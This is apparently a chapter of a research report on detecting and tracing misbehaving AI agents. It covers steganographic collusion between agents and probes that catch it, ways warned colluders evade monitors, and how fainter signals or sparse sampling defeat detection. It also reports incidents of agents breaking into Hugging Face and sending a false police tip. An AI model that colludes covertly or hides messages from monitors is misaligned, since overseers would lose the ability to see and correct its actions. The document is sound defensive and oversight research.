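OpenAI's agents left their notes in the open, in a folder that hardly anyone checked. Agents could instead use steganography to hide messages in text that people read every day, so reading the log would not reveal them. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence, including small statistical changes in the text, activity inside the models, and results that agents would be unlikely to reach independently.

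### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) gives the standard version of the problem, which Simmons first posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. If the warden finds a code, both go into solitary confinement, so their messages have to look like ordinary prison letters. In the AI version, the prisoners are two agents and the warden is a monitor. The warden only has to work out whether there is a hidden message, not what it means.

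Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's decision as a statistical test. Every possible message x has some probability of appearing when nobody is hiding anything, written P(x), and some probability of appearing when somebody is, written Q(x). The relative entropy measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

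With the natural logarithm, ln, the result is in units called nats. It is zero only if each message has the same probability in both cases.

If messages with hidden content have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, no test of the content can do better than chance. A test that flags 1% of ordinary messages will also flag 1% of those with something hidden in them. Cachin showed that secure schemes exist as long as the ordinary content meets certain conditions. Language models may be able to use such schemes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that models with coding tools can implement secure steganography.

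### What a small difference gives away

If the relative entropy is small but above zero, the warden has a slight chance of success. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses a standard inequality to show how slight:

share of hidden messages caught ≤ false-alarm rate + √(D ÷ 2)

Suppose a phrase appears in 50% of an agent's ordinary messages and 55% of its messages that hide something, and nothing else differs. The relative entropy is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.005 nats. The square root of half of that, 0.05, limits how far a warden's detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate when checking messages one at a time. A warden who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore catch at most 6% of the messages that hide something.

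The warden does much better by testing many messages together. When messages are independent, their relative entropies add, so 100 messages provide 100 times as much evidence as one. The best test in this example counts how often the phrase appears and raises an alarm if the count is above a threshold that only 1% of innocent agents would exceed.

| Messages from the agent | Total relative entropy (nats) | Upper limit from the formula | Chance that the best test catches the agent |
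|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 6% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 51% | 9% |
| 400 | 2 | 100% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 100% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 100% | 98% |

An agent can make its signal harder to detect by signalling more faintly. If the phrase appeared in 50.5% of its messages instead of 55%, the relative entropy per message would fall to about a hundredth of its value, and the warden would need roughly 100,000 messages instead of 1,000 to have the same 80% chance of detecting the signal. If the phrase stayed at 55% but the warden saw only a random quarter of the 1,000 messages, its chance would fall from 80% to about 23%.

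Ghanem suggests that agents may need to share only one to three bits of information per round to collude effectively, such as which agent should win an auction. Agents could also spread a signal over many sessions, which few people are likely to test for. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

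The example also makes the warden's task easier by assuming that the warden knows which phrase to count and exactly how common it usually is. In practice, a new topic or a model update could change the phrase's frequency by more than five points.

Even perfect steganography hides only the message. If the receiving agent acts on it, its behaviour may show that it knew something it shouldn't have. The agents' internal computations may also contain evidence, which a warden who reads only their letters would not see.

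### Probes on the models' internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes and writes text. Rose and colleagues trained probes to recognise colluding agents and tested the probes on a benchmark called NARCBench. In the training tasks, four agents discuss a choice as a committee and then vote. In half of the 100 runs, two agents have privately agreed to push the worse option.

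The researchers then applied the probes, with no further training, to tasks that were not in their training data. In 72 runs, the agents did other kinds of group work, such as reviewing code or framing a news story, and in half of these runs two agents colluded. In another 40 runs, the agents played blackjack. In 20 of them, one agent kept track of the cards and used innocent-sounding table talk to tell a partner when to bet high. The agents invented a new signalling scheme each time.

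The researchers tried five ways of combining the probe readings from the four agents. The table gives the AUROC of the best one for each model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Model | Familiar committee tasks | Other unseen tasks | Hidden signals in blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
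| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

(GPT-OSS-20B's figure for the other unseen tasks covers only three of the six kinds, because it produced no usable collusion in the rest.)

According to Chu's survey, detection on NARCBench is perfect for familiar schemes and drops sharply elsewhere. In the current version of the NARCBench paper, detection drops on the other group tasks but stays almost perfect for the hidden signals. Language models that read only the blackjack transcripts could not tell the collusive games from the honest ones unless they had examples of the kind of signalling involved. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet examples from the committee tasks, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

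The table somewhat overstates how well the probes would work in practice, because a company would have to choose one of the five methods before knowing which would work best. The method that scored 0.99 on blackjack with GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.76 with DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 on the other unseen tasks with Qwen3-32B.

AUROC is also a poor measure of how a detector performs when false alarms have to be rare. On the other unseen tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of the collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. On blackjack, one method caught them all. But there were only 20 honest games, and a detector with no false alarms in 20 games could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

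### Collusion or the instruction to collude?

All the colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and none of the honest agents did. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) checked this by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse.

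One experiment used committee discussions with Qwen3-14B, including 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 innocent runs. Some of the agents' messages were also scored again after the instruction and the private conversation were removed from the model's input.

| How the researchers trained the probe | AUROC, colluders against refusers | The same with the instruction removed | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
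|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench's method | 0.46 | Not reported | 6% |
| With refusers among the innocent examples | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| On agents free to join or refuse | 0.93 | 0.73 | 19–45%, depending on the innocent examples |

NARCBench's method did not distinguish colluders from refusers at all. The probe in the middle row does very well only when the instruction is present, which suggests that it relied mostly on the instruction and the refusal note. The drop without the instruction was smaller with two other models and on a code-review task, where AUROC was still between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing the instruction also gives the probe an unfamiliar kind of input, which could account for some of the drop. But the bottom probe kept more of its accuracy after the same change, probably because all its training examples had the same instruction and differed only in what the agent chose.

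Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose internal state differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They did not repeat the blackjack test. The colluding players in that game had also been told to collude, so the near-perfect scores may partly reflect their instructions rather than the hidden signals.

An operator who has the prompts could find an ordinary instruction to collude by reading them. A detector that recognises instructions can still be useful when the instruction is somewhere the monitor can't look, for example if an attacker slipped it into a document or somebody trained the goal into the model. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second case by training a collusive goal into some agents and giving every agent the same honest prompt. The probe from the middle row of the table distinguished these agents from honestly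 trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold set on the earlier data, it flagged every group that contained them, but also 21% to 28% of the innocent groups.

Timing can also inflate a detector's score. NARCBench scored its committee discussions after the vote, when the result was already visible. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, a rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it.

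Reading the discussion did not help much either. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Even a classifier given each agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Many of the silent attempts failed, so the 57% figure overstates the harm, but a company would still want to know about them.

Agents that know about a probe may become harder to catch. The monitor caught 87% of attempts without a warning, 71% when the researchers warned all agents about it, and 55% when they told the colluders to evade it. Much of the loss came from a general fall in scores, which the researchers could largely correct by resetting the threshold. They did not test agents trained to beat the probe.

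Most alarms would be false if collusion were rare, as with manipulative chatbot conversations. If 100 out of 100,000 groups of agents colluded, the best version of the probe trained on free choices would find 45 of them and wrongly flag 999 other groups at a 1% false-alarm rate. At 0.1%, it would find 24 and wrongly flag about 100.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

The evidence is weaker for agents that start colluding by themselves. Rose and colleagues recreated an experiment in which two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sharing enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. The best of the five methods detected this with an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than chance. The agents explained the collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. They may have just judged badly, in which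 case there was no secret to detect.

Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on data released from the original version of this experiment and got an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly in those conversations. The two results don't settle whether monitoring text or internal activity works better in general. A company that can monitor both has good reason to do so, since the text check takes little compute and worked on one set of conversations.

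### Auditing what a group achieves

A monitor can also examine who benefits rather than how agents communicate. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that are supposed to cooperate on a shared task, such as dividing up software work or scheduling meetings.

Their main measure is regret, the difference between what an agent gained and the most it could have gained, given what the others did. An agent that takes a job worth 6 points when it could have had one worth 8 has a regret of 2. If two suspected colluders have an average regret of 1 and the other agents average 3, the suspects have an advantage of 2. The calculation uses only the agents' choices, so a hidden code doesn't conceal this advantage.

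To test whether agents would collude without being told to, the researchers gave two of them a private channel but did not suggest misusing it. They also ran the same tasks without the channel for comparison, using 19 models and ten random starting points for each. Another language model rated how collusive the conversations were on a scale from 0 to 5.

The private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval included zero (−0.52 to 1.19), so there may have been no real gain. The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair gained an advantage, but the researchers had chosen that model because it had shown a large effect in the first test.

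Some agents planned to favour each other but didn't do so, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In these cases, a monitor that read only the conversations would overstate the harm, while one that checked only the results would miss the attempt.

*Colosseum* tests private channels rather than hidden codes. To use its measures, someone has to define what the group was supposed to achieve, calculate what each agent could have gained, and know which agents to suspect, which takes more information than most operators have. The paper also does not report how often the measures would raise a false alarm. A company with 50 agents has 1,225 possible pairs, so checking them all at a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 61 pairs by chance.

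### Agents that belong to different companies

Probes need access to every agent's internal activity, which is impractical when the agents belong to competitors. Ghanem's method, dated August 2026, is meant for this situation. In one of his examples, agents from rival firms submit bids on a procurement platform. Some of the agents secretly agree whose turn it is to win, but every bid looks reasonable. The platform can see the bids, the tool calls and the timing, but not the models or their private instructions.

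The proposed detector combines signs of unusual wording, timing and patterns of tool use with an estimate of whether what the agents write is linked to who wins across many rounds. To judge whether such a link could be a coincidence, it repeatedly shuffles the agents' identities and recalculates the link. If only one shuffle in 1,000 produces a link as strong as the real one, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

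Nobody yet knows how well this works. The paper offers a design and a theoretical limit but no measured detection rate, and it labels all its accuracy figures as illustrative placeholders. The planned tests are more demanding than most, because the colluding agents would keep changing their code in response to the detector.

A supplier with spare capacity may write a more confident bid and then win because its price is low, which would link wording to outcome without any collusion. The detector sets its threshold using runs without collusion. A researcher can simulate such runs, but the operator of a platform full of competitors may not know of any period when they were honest.

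### What each method needs

| | Probes | Group results, as in *Colosseum* | Ghanem's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Yes, for every agent | No | No |
| Messages | Only the activations from writing them | Only for the language model's rating | Yes, though some can be missing |
| Results of the agents' actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other requirements | Examples of collusive and honest runs | A defined goal and known suspects | Honest runs to set the threshold |
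| Who could use it | A company that hosts all the models | An operator with a measurable task | A shared platform |
| Measured on hidden signals | AUROC of 0.99–1.00 in one game | No | No |

The methods could be used together. A platform might notice that two suppliers take turns winning and ask the providers to examine those suppliers' agents, which would avoid searching every pair. But ordinary text logs don't contain activations, so the providers would have to run the probes while the agents were working or save enough of the conversation to recreate the activations later.

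The blackjack test also shows that the right outcome measure can reveal collusion. Rose and colleagues compared the partner's bets with the card count to confirm that the agents had colluded. A casino that tracked both could have spotted the link without a probe, but most monitors won't know in advance which two things to compare.

### Rewriting messages to remove hidden signals

An operator can try to destroy hidden messages instead of detecting them. A trusted model paraphrases each message before passing it on, so the recipient gets the meaning but not the exact words. Any signal that depended on the choice of words should be lost.

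Postal censors in the twentieth century paraphrased messages to disrupt hidden codes. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change disrupted the code and also exposed it. An operator could test for hidden signals between two AI agents by paraphrasing their messages in a randomly chosen half of its runs. If the agents coordinate much less well in those runs, their exact wording was probably carrying information.

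Paraphrasing doesn't remove a signal carried by an agent's choice of facts, because a faithful paraphrase keeps those facts. It also leaves message timing and tool use unchanged. Rose and colleagues cite experiments in which paraphrasing was not enough to stop hidden communication. In some of these experiments, the agents had learned to communicate this way during training without being told to.

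Paraphrasing also interferes with legitimate work. A paraphrased program may not run, and a small change to a contract may alter who has to pay. An operator could exempt code, names and figures, but agents could then hide signals in the exempt parts. Operators can measure how much paraphrasing interferes with their own tasks by comparing how often agents succeed with and without it. They should also keep the original messages, because paraphrasing may remove the hidden signals an investigator would look for.

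### High prices without messages

Agents may not need to exchange messages to reach a result that looks like collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms. The prices settled above the competitive level, although nobody had told the agents to collude. The agents could see one another's past prices but could not send messages.

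There is no hidden text here for a search to find. Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Rose and colleagues require communication, but they define it to include observing what other agents have done, so watching a competitor's prices could qualify. Nakamura and colleagues note that automated price coordination makes competition law harder to enforce.

Investigators would have to rely on the prices themselves. Suppose firms in a market would charge £8 if they competed fully and £12 if they acted together as a monopoly. A price of £11 is three-quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which deserves an explanation. But the competitive price depends on the firms' costs, and an outsider who underestimates those costs will see collusion where there is none.

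A company can learn more about its pricing agent by running it in a simulated market. It can cut a simulated competitor's price and check whether the agent briefly cuts its own, then raises it again once the competitor does. This pattern could keep prices high without any agreement. The company would have a complete record of each decision, but it might show only an agent trying to earn more for its owner.

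### Traits that pass through training data

Information can also pass between models when one trains on text that another wrote. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, the copy came to prefer owls too, even after they filtered out anything that referred to the trait. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models, which suggests that the data carried patterns specific to a model family.

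This differs from the prisoners' problem because neither model is trying to send or decode a message. A person reading the numbers would find no mention of owls, and a monitor looking for secret cooperation between agents would be looking for the wrong thing.

In Cachin's terms, the numbers from the owl-loving model must differ statistically from those of an ordinary model, or a student could not learn anything different from them. But a company that doesn't know which trait to look for may struggle to find the difference. Recording which model produced each set of training data is easier. If a model later behaves strangely, the company can check whether the model that supplied its data behaves the same way. The company could also use data from an unrelated model, although that model may have its own faults.

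### Outside experiments

There seem to be no confirmed cases of AI agents using steganography to communicate with each other outside experiments. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because successful steganography leaves an ordinary-looking log, and the probes that detected it best need access to all the agents involved, which few organisations have.

Agents may also have had little reason to hide their messages so far, since OpenAI's agents could coordinate through mostly readable notes. Better monitoring of ordinary channels could change this. If developers train agents against a monitor that penalises open coordination, the agents may learn to coordinate in ways the monitor misses. Developers should therefore keep some detectors out of training and use them only for testing.

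## Tracing an agent to its operator with planted signals

Investigators can plant signals for agents to read, such as the canaries that Chocron and colleagues propose. When an agent running on a hosted model reads a canary, it normally sends the text to the model's provider, which can then search its logs for the session and find the account behind it.

### How the protocol works

Suppose Nadia keeps receiving harassing messages from an account under an invented name and suspects that an agent is writing them. She reports this to the chat service's abuse team. The team acts as the "authority", the protocol's term for an organisation that providers have agreed to accept requests from. It could also be a police force. The search then takes five steps:

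1. The authority draws up a set of signals that would look normal in this conversation and secretly picks some of them at random.
2. It works the chosen signals into Nadia's next replies, which the agent has to read to continue the conversation.
3. It notes when the agent receives them. In a chat, this is the time of the message. On a web page or in a file, the authority needs a trigger that fires when someone opens it.
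4. It sends the provider the chosen signals and a narrow time window. The provider searches the sessions active in that window and lists those that contain enough of the signals.
5. Staff at the provider review the list. They can warn the operator or suspend the account themselves, or give the authority the account details if it has the legal right to them.

The authority plants *k* signals, and a session counts as a match if the provider finds at least *m* of them in it. Raising *m* reduces false matches but makes it easier to miss the real agent, because some signals may not reach the model.

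Nadia can't send a request to the provider herself. Chocron and colleagues allow only authorities to send requests, to limit the number of searches and make misuse easier to trace.

### Exact strings and signals that survive rewriting

The simplest signal is a lexical canary, an exact string such as the made-up reference number RMA-7T4Q19, which the provider can find with an ordinary text search. Six random letters and digits give about 2.2 billion combinations, so one such code is enough if the operator isn't trying to hide. Even if a million other sessions each contained a random code in the same format, the chance that any of them matched would be about 1 in 2,000.

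An operator who expects a search can use software to rewrite incoming text before it reaches the model, which may remove or change a planted reference number. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content rather than particular words, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call or the purpose and layout of a web page. The provider needs a trained classifier to recognise them.

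Their main argument is that an operator can't remove a well-chosen signal without making the agent less effective. A scam agent that can't tell whether its target is anxious or suspicious will respond badly. The operator also doesn't know which conversation is with the authority or which signals the authority chose, so the software would have to strip this information from every conversation, including those with real victims. The same is true of some exact strings, such as file names. An agent exploring a computer network can't open a file if its operator has removed the file's name.

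The argument is much weaker for some of the semantic canaries the researchers tested, such as a customer's habit of adding remarks in parentheses or of saying what something isn't before saying what it is. An agent can sell someone a gym membership without noticing either habit, so an operator would lose little by removing them.

Choosing the signals secretly protects only against light filtering. In one of the paper's examples, the authority plants 25 of 50 possible signals and requires 18 to survive. An operator who blocks eight of the 50 escapes only if all eight were planted, and the probability of that is 0.2% (0.38% by the paper's approximation). An operator who blocks 20 would escape about 93% of the time, so the authority has to rely on the damage that so much filtering does to the agent.

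### Tests on three kinds of agent

An earlier version of the paper reports experiments with agents that chat, read web pages and attack computer systems. The table shows the results for semantic canaries.

| Setting | Signals needed for a match | Real sessions found | Found after rewriting | Innocent sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | About 100% | 82% | None of about 7,000 |
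| Hacking exercises | 1 of 5 | 100% | 100% | Close to none |

A language model wrote all the chat conversations, which covered 42 scenarios ranging from customer support to scams. Each conversation had 12 messages, six of them from the person talking to the agent. Six messages leave little room for 20 habits of style, so a suspicious operator might notice that the person had started writing strangely.

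Exact codes worked almost perfectly in the chats when nobody altered the text. After the text was rewritten, the provider would have found only about 20% of the codes according to the main text, although about 60% survived according to an appendix. Either rate is too low for an authority to rely on a single code against an operator who is trying to hide.

Codes on web pages can disappear even when the operator isn't trying to avoid being traced, because many agents clean up a page before sending it to the model. Under the harshest of seven common clean-up methods, in which a language model filters the page for important content, an invented book number in the visible text survived 84.5% of the time, while a code in a hidden comment survived 2.5% of the time. An authority that doesn't know how the agent reads pages should put the code where a human reader would see it.

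The hacking exercises are the best test of whether evasion hurts the agent's performance. An agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small downloadable model, had to break into 15 practice websites. When software tried to remove the planted identifiers, the agent's successes fell from 23 of 45 runs to 4, though 77% of the planted filenames and 50% of the hidden form values still reached the model. The software may also have damaged other useful text, so the drop doesn't show how much the agent needed the identifiers.

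Rewriting lowered the agent's success rate less in the runs with five semantic canaries, from 42% to 31%. With 45 runs in each condition, that drop could be due to chance. In this test, the provider would still have found every run despite the rewriting, but an operator who tried to remove the signals might not have made the agent much less successful.

The researchers acknowledge that they used few model families. In the chat test, versions of the same Qwen model wrote the conversations, inserted the signals and rewrote the text, and the detector also relied on that model's internal activity. A detector may do worse when the provider, the operator and the authority all use different models.

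### How many innocent sessions would match?

The expected number of innocent matches is the chance that one innocent session matches multiplied by the number of sessions in the time window. Even a 1% chance can produce many innocent matches at a large provider, which handles many sessions at once.

| Signals planted | Chance of an innocent match | In 10,000 sessions | In 1,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
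| 20 in a chat, 7 needed | About 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 on a web page, 3 needed | At most about 0.04% | Up to 4 | Up to about 430 |
| One random code | Close to 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The researchers found no false matches among about 7,000 web pages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04%. A session in which an agent reads dozens of pages would have more chances to match than a single page.)

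With a million sessions in the window, the provider's staff would have to find the agent harassing Nadia among 10,000 innocent customers. The rule in Chocron and colleagues' chat test would not produce a small list at that scale, although they describe the result as a small, ranked list and write of searching "millions of concurrent sessions". Ranking the matches by score would help if the real session reliably came near the top.

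The paper argues that false matches become rapidly less likely as the authority plants and requires more signals. That would be true if each signal appeared in innocent text independently of the others, but the paper's results for forum threads suggest that they don't. The researchers set the detector to wrongly find each signal about 1% of the time, so if the errors were independent, the chance of finding 13 of 20 signals in an innocent thread should have been less than one in a billion billion. The measured rate was about one in a hundred, and requiring 13 signals identified only about 73% of the real sessions. The detector may have made more errors than intended, but the errors must also have clustered, for example because a long, chatty thread contains many habits of style.

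An authority could shorten the list by planting a fresh set of signals in each of three later exchanges and asking which account matched every time. If false matches were independent between exchanges, about one innocent session in a million would match all three, while the real one would match all three 91% of the time. False matches may not be fully independent, since somebody whose conversations resemble the planted style once may do so again. The provider could also compare what each candidate session wrote with the messages Nadia received. That check uses different evidence, so it should remove many innocent sessions that share only a style.

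### What the search would cost

Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact strings in up to 13,000 sessions. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, so a million sessions would take about 77 times as long as their largest test, though providers can split the work between many machines. Searching text in the numerical form that models use was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter, and the provider may already store text in that form.

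They did not time searches for semantic canaries, which could take far more computing resources, depending on what the provider has kept. Their chat detector reads 6,656 numbers from inside the model for each token. At two bytes a number, storing them for a million sessions of 10,000 tokens would take about 130 terabytes. A provider would probably do better to keep only the text and run a small classifier on it when a request arrives.

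### What the method assumes

This method works only if the agent's model runs on a provider's servers. It can still reach serious attackers, because some of them use hosted models. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But downloadable models are good enough for some harmful tasks, such as identifying anonymous interviewees, and the method can't trace agents whose operators run these models themselves.

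The authority also has to know which provider to ask, or ask them all. Pasquini and colleagues' decoys could narrow the choice by identifying the agent's model. In a test with four candidates, the decoys also identified the harness, the software that runs the model's commands, 92% of the time. A model's name is most useful for identifying the provider when only one company hosts the model. Pasquini and colleagues mention an attack that security researchers traced to a DeepSeek model because the attacker had left session logs exposed. Many companies host DeepSeek's downloadable models, and an attacker can also run them privately, so the model's name alone would not have been enough to identify a provider.

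Tracing also works only if the provider keeps the text until an authority accepts the case and sends its request. If the signal is an exact string, the authority could give it to the provider in advance, and software could watch for it in live traffic without storing anything else. This would avoid the retention problem, but the provider would have to scan the text of customers whom nobody suspects.

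The provider also has to search honestly and not warn the operator, and the protocol's guarantees don't cover dishonest providers. But in July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face and sent the false tip to Philadelphia police belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone requesting a trace in either case would have been asking the company to look for evidence of its own mistake.

A correct match identifies an account, but not necessarily the person behind the agent. The account could belong to a company that builds an agent service on a hosted model and serves thousands of customers through one key. The provider would then have to pass the request on to that company, which would need its own log to find the right customer. A criminal may also be using a stolen key. For these reasons, suspending an account to stop further harm requires less certainty than naming its holder as the culprit.

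### How an authority could misuse the search

A government could plant a distinctive sentence on an opposition website and ask a provider which accounts' agents had read it. The search would work exactly as it did for Nadia and give the government a list of readers.

Chocron and colleagues recognise this risk. They want providers to authenticate each request, check that it has a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests, keep a record for auditors, and review any match before revealing someone's identity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses agent identity in China, similarly defines accountability as a reliable path from an agent's action to a legally responsible person or organisation, with due process controlling who can follow it. These safeguards depend on someone being able to refuse a request, and a provider may find it hard to refuse the government of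 the country where it operates, even when the request has no good basis.

The choice of signal also affects privacy. A search for a random code returns only sessions that contain it, while the chat rule in the tests would send 1% of innocent sessions to a reviewer. It would be sensible to start with a code and use semantic canaries only when there is evidence that the operator is rewriting text.

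### Which acts the method can reach

The method works best when the agent is still talking to somebody. After the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, its account remained active on GitHub. Shambaugh or GitHub could have put a tracing code in a reply, and an authority could have asked providers to search for it. The operator used several providers, but one match would have been enough to find an account. In the British test, the agent kept arguing with the maintainers about its malicious code, so they could also have put a tracing code in their replies.

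Moderators could, in principle, also have used a planted signal to trace the Zurich experiment on Reddit. The models read users' posts, so a moderator could have posted a code and waited for one of the team's accounts to reply. But the moderators would first have had to suspect those accounts, and the team's use of several models would have made tracing harder.

When nobody can write to the agent, the authority has to prepare something the agent will visit, as with the decoys for automated readers. This is easy if the agent returns to the same page every hour. It is harder if the agent is working through a company's staff directory, because the authority has to guess who comes next, and harder still if the only clue is the type of organisation the agent attacks. Chocron and colleagues used pages and practice websites they controlled, and have not fully tested the method on agents whose next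 move is uncertain.

Planted signals usually can't trace an agent after it has finished acting. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no way to send anything to the agent behind the false tip. But Chocron and colleagues note that a string from text the agent has already read can serve as a canary if it is long enough to be unique within the time window. The police knew that the tip arrived at 11:27 p.m., so a provider could have searched for sessions from about that time containing the wording of that murder's page. The police would not have needed to plant anything, but they would have had to suspect an agent and ask the right provider while it still had the text.

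Tracing an agent is harder when the signal is planted in stored data, such as a downloaded archive. Nobody would know when the agent read the signal, so the provider would have to search its entire log instead of a few minutes of it.

### Records that agents sign as they work

Planted signals can help recover a link that nobody recorded. A company that runs a group of agents can instead make them record the links between their actions from the start. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes such a system, mainly for agents that control machines in factories and warehouses. Each agent signs every message it sends to another and lists the earlier messages it acted on. Software regularly seals these messages into a record that nobody can change without detection. After an accident, the system replays events with particular commands removed to find which ones made a difference. If either of two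 commands alone would have caused the accident, the system assigns each a responsibility of one half. It also checks whether an agent broke a rule, so an agent that correctly passed on a bad order can count as a cause without being at fault.

In simulations, forged entries did not affect Audita's findings because they lacked valid signatures. Without signatures and seals, the same forgeries made an innocent agent appear responsible in all 450 trials. Audita could not prevent deletions, but it flagged them and gave a range for each agent's responsibility that always included the true value. Signatures would not have prevented the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts, because a signature shows only who wrote an entry.

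Audita depends on agents communicating through the recorded channel, keeping their keys safe and running on software that can repeat events exactly. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the channel, Audita could not detect some of the responsibility, though it still blamed no innocent agent. Exact replay is often impossible with hosted models, so Audita can offer only statistical evidence for them. On 184 existing logs that nobody could replay, a reduced version named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language models that only read the log (41% to 51%). The computing time for the full analysis doubles with each additional command it has to consider and reaches about a second at eight commands.

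Linking agents' records may help even without Audita's full analysis. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) compared the ordinary records of groups of agents with records that connected each agent's output to what other agents did with it. The connected records raised the score for attribution after an incident from 29.7% to 95.5%, where 100% is perfect and both missed culprits and wrongly blamed agents lower the score.

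Nadia can plant a signal in her replies to a stranger's agent without its operator's cooperation. She can't require the agent to sign its messages, the way a factory owner can require it of every agent on the premises.

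## Rules that require agents to be identified and logged

An organization can require every agent on its own systems to sign its messages, but only a law could require the same of agents run by outsiders. Current laws require much less. The European Union and California make some AI systems tell people that they are not human, but this notice doesn't tell people who runs the agent. The EU will also make some systems keep logs.

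### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that develops an AI system for direct contact with people must design it so that they learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The company must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, although the 2026 amendments to the Act gave companies a few more months to do this for systems already on the market. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

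California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot.

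The California law probably wouldn't have covered the Zurich team's Reddit accounts. They weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election, and because a researcher checked every comment, they may not have counted as bots. Article 50 of the AI Act isn't limited to sales and elections, but the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the team could have tried to rely on that exemption.

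Even a notice that fully complies with these laws gives the reader only the least specific of three pieces of information:

| What the recipient learns | What they can do with it | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this | Decide how far to trust it | Article 50 and, for some purposes, California's law |
| Which agent it is | Recognise it again, block it or report it | An agent identifier |
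| Who answers for it | Ask them to stop, or sue them | A registry, an account record or a court order |

Both laws also protect people rather than websites. If an agent buys a kettle on a shop's website without communicating with anyone, neither disclosure rule clearly requires it to tell the shop that it is an agent.

### The EU's logging duties

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the developer, and Article 26 the operator, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

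The amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So the AI Act does not yet require anyone to keep logs of this kind.

Six months is much longer than the 30 days providers usually keep text, and would have covered the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the false tip to Philadelphia police. But filling in web forms doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, so the duty would not have applied to a similar agent in Europe.

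Article 12 also leaves open much of what logs must contain. It requires them to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for those systems must include when each use started and ended and who checked the result. A log of a hiring agent's actions might satisfy the Act without recording which helper agent rejected an applicant or who gave that agent its instructions.

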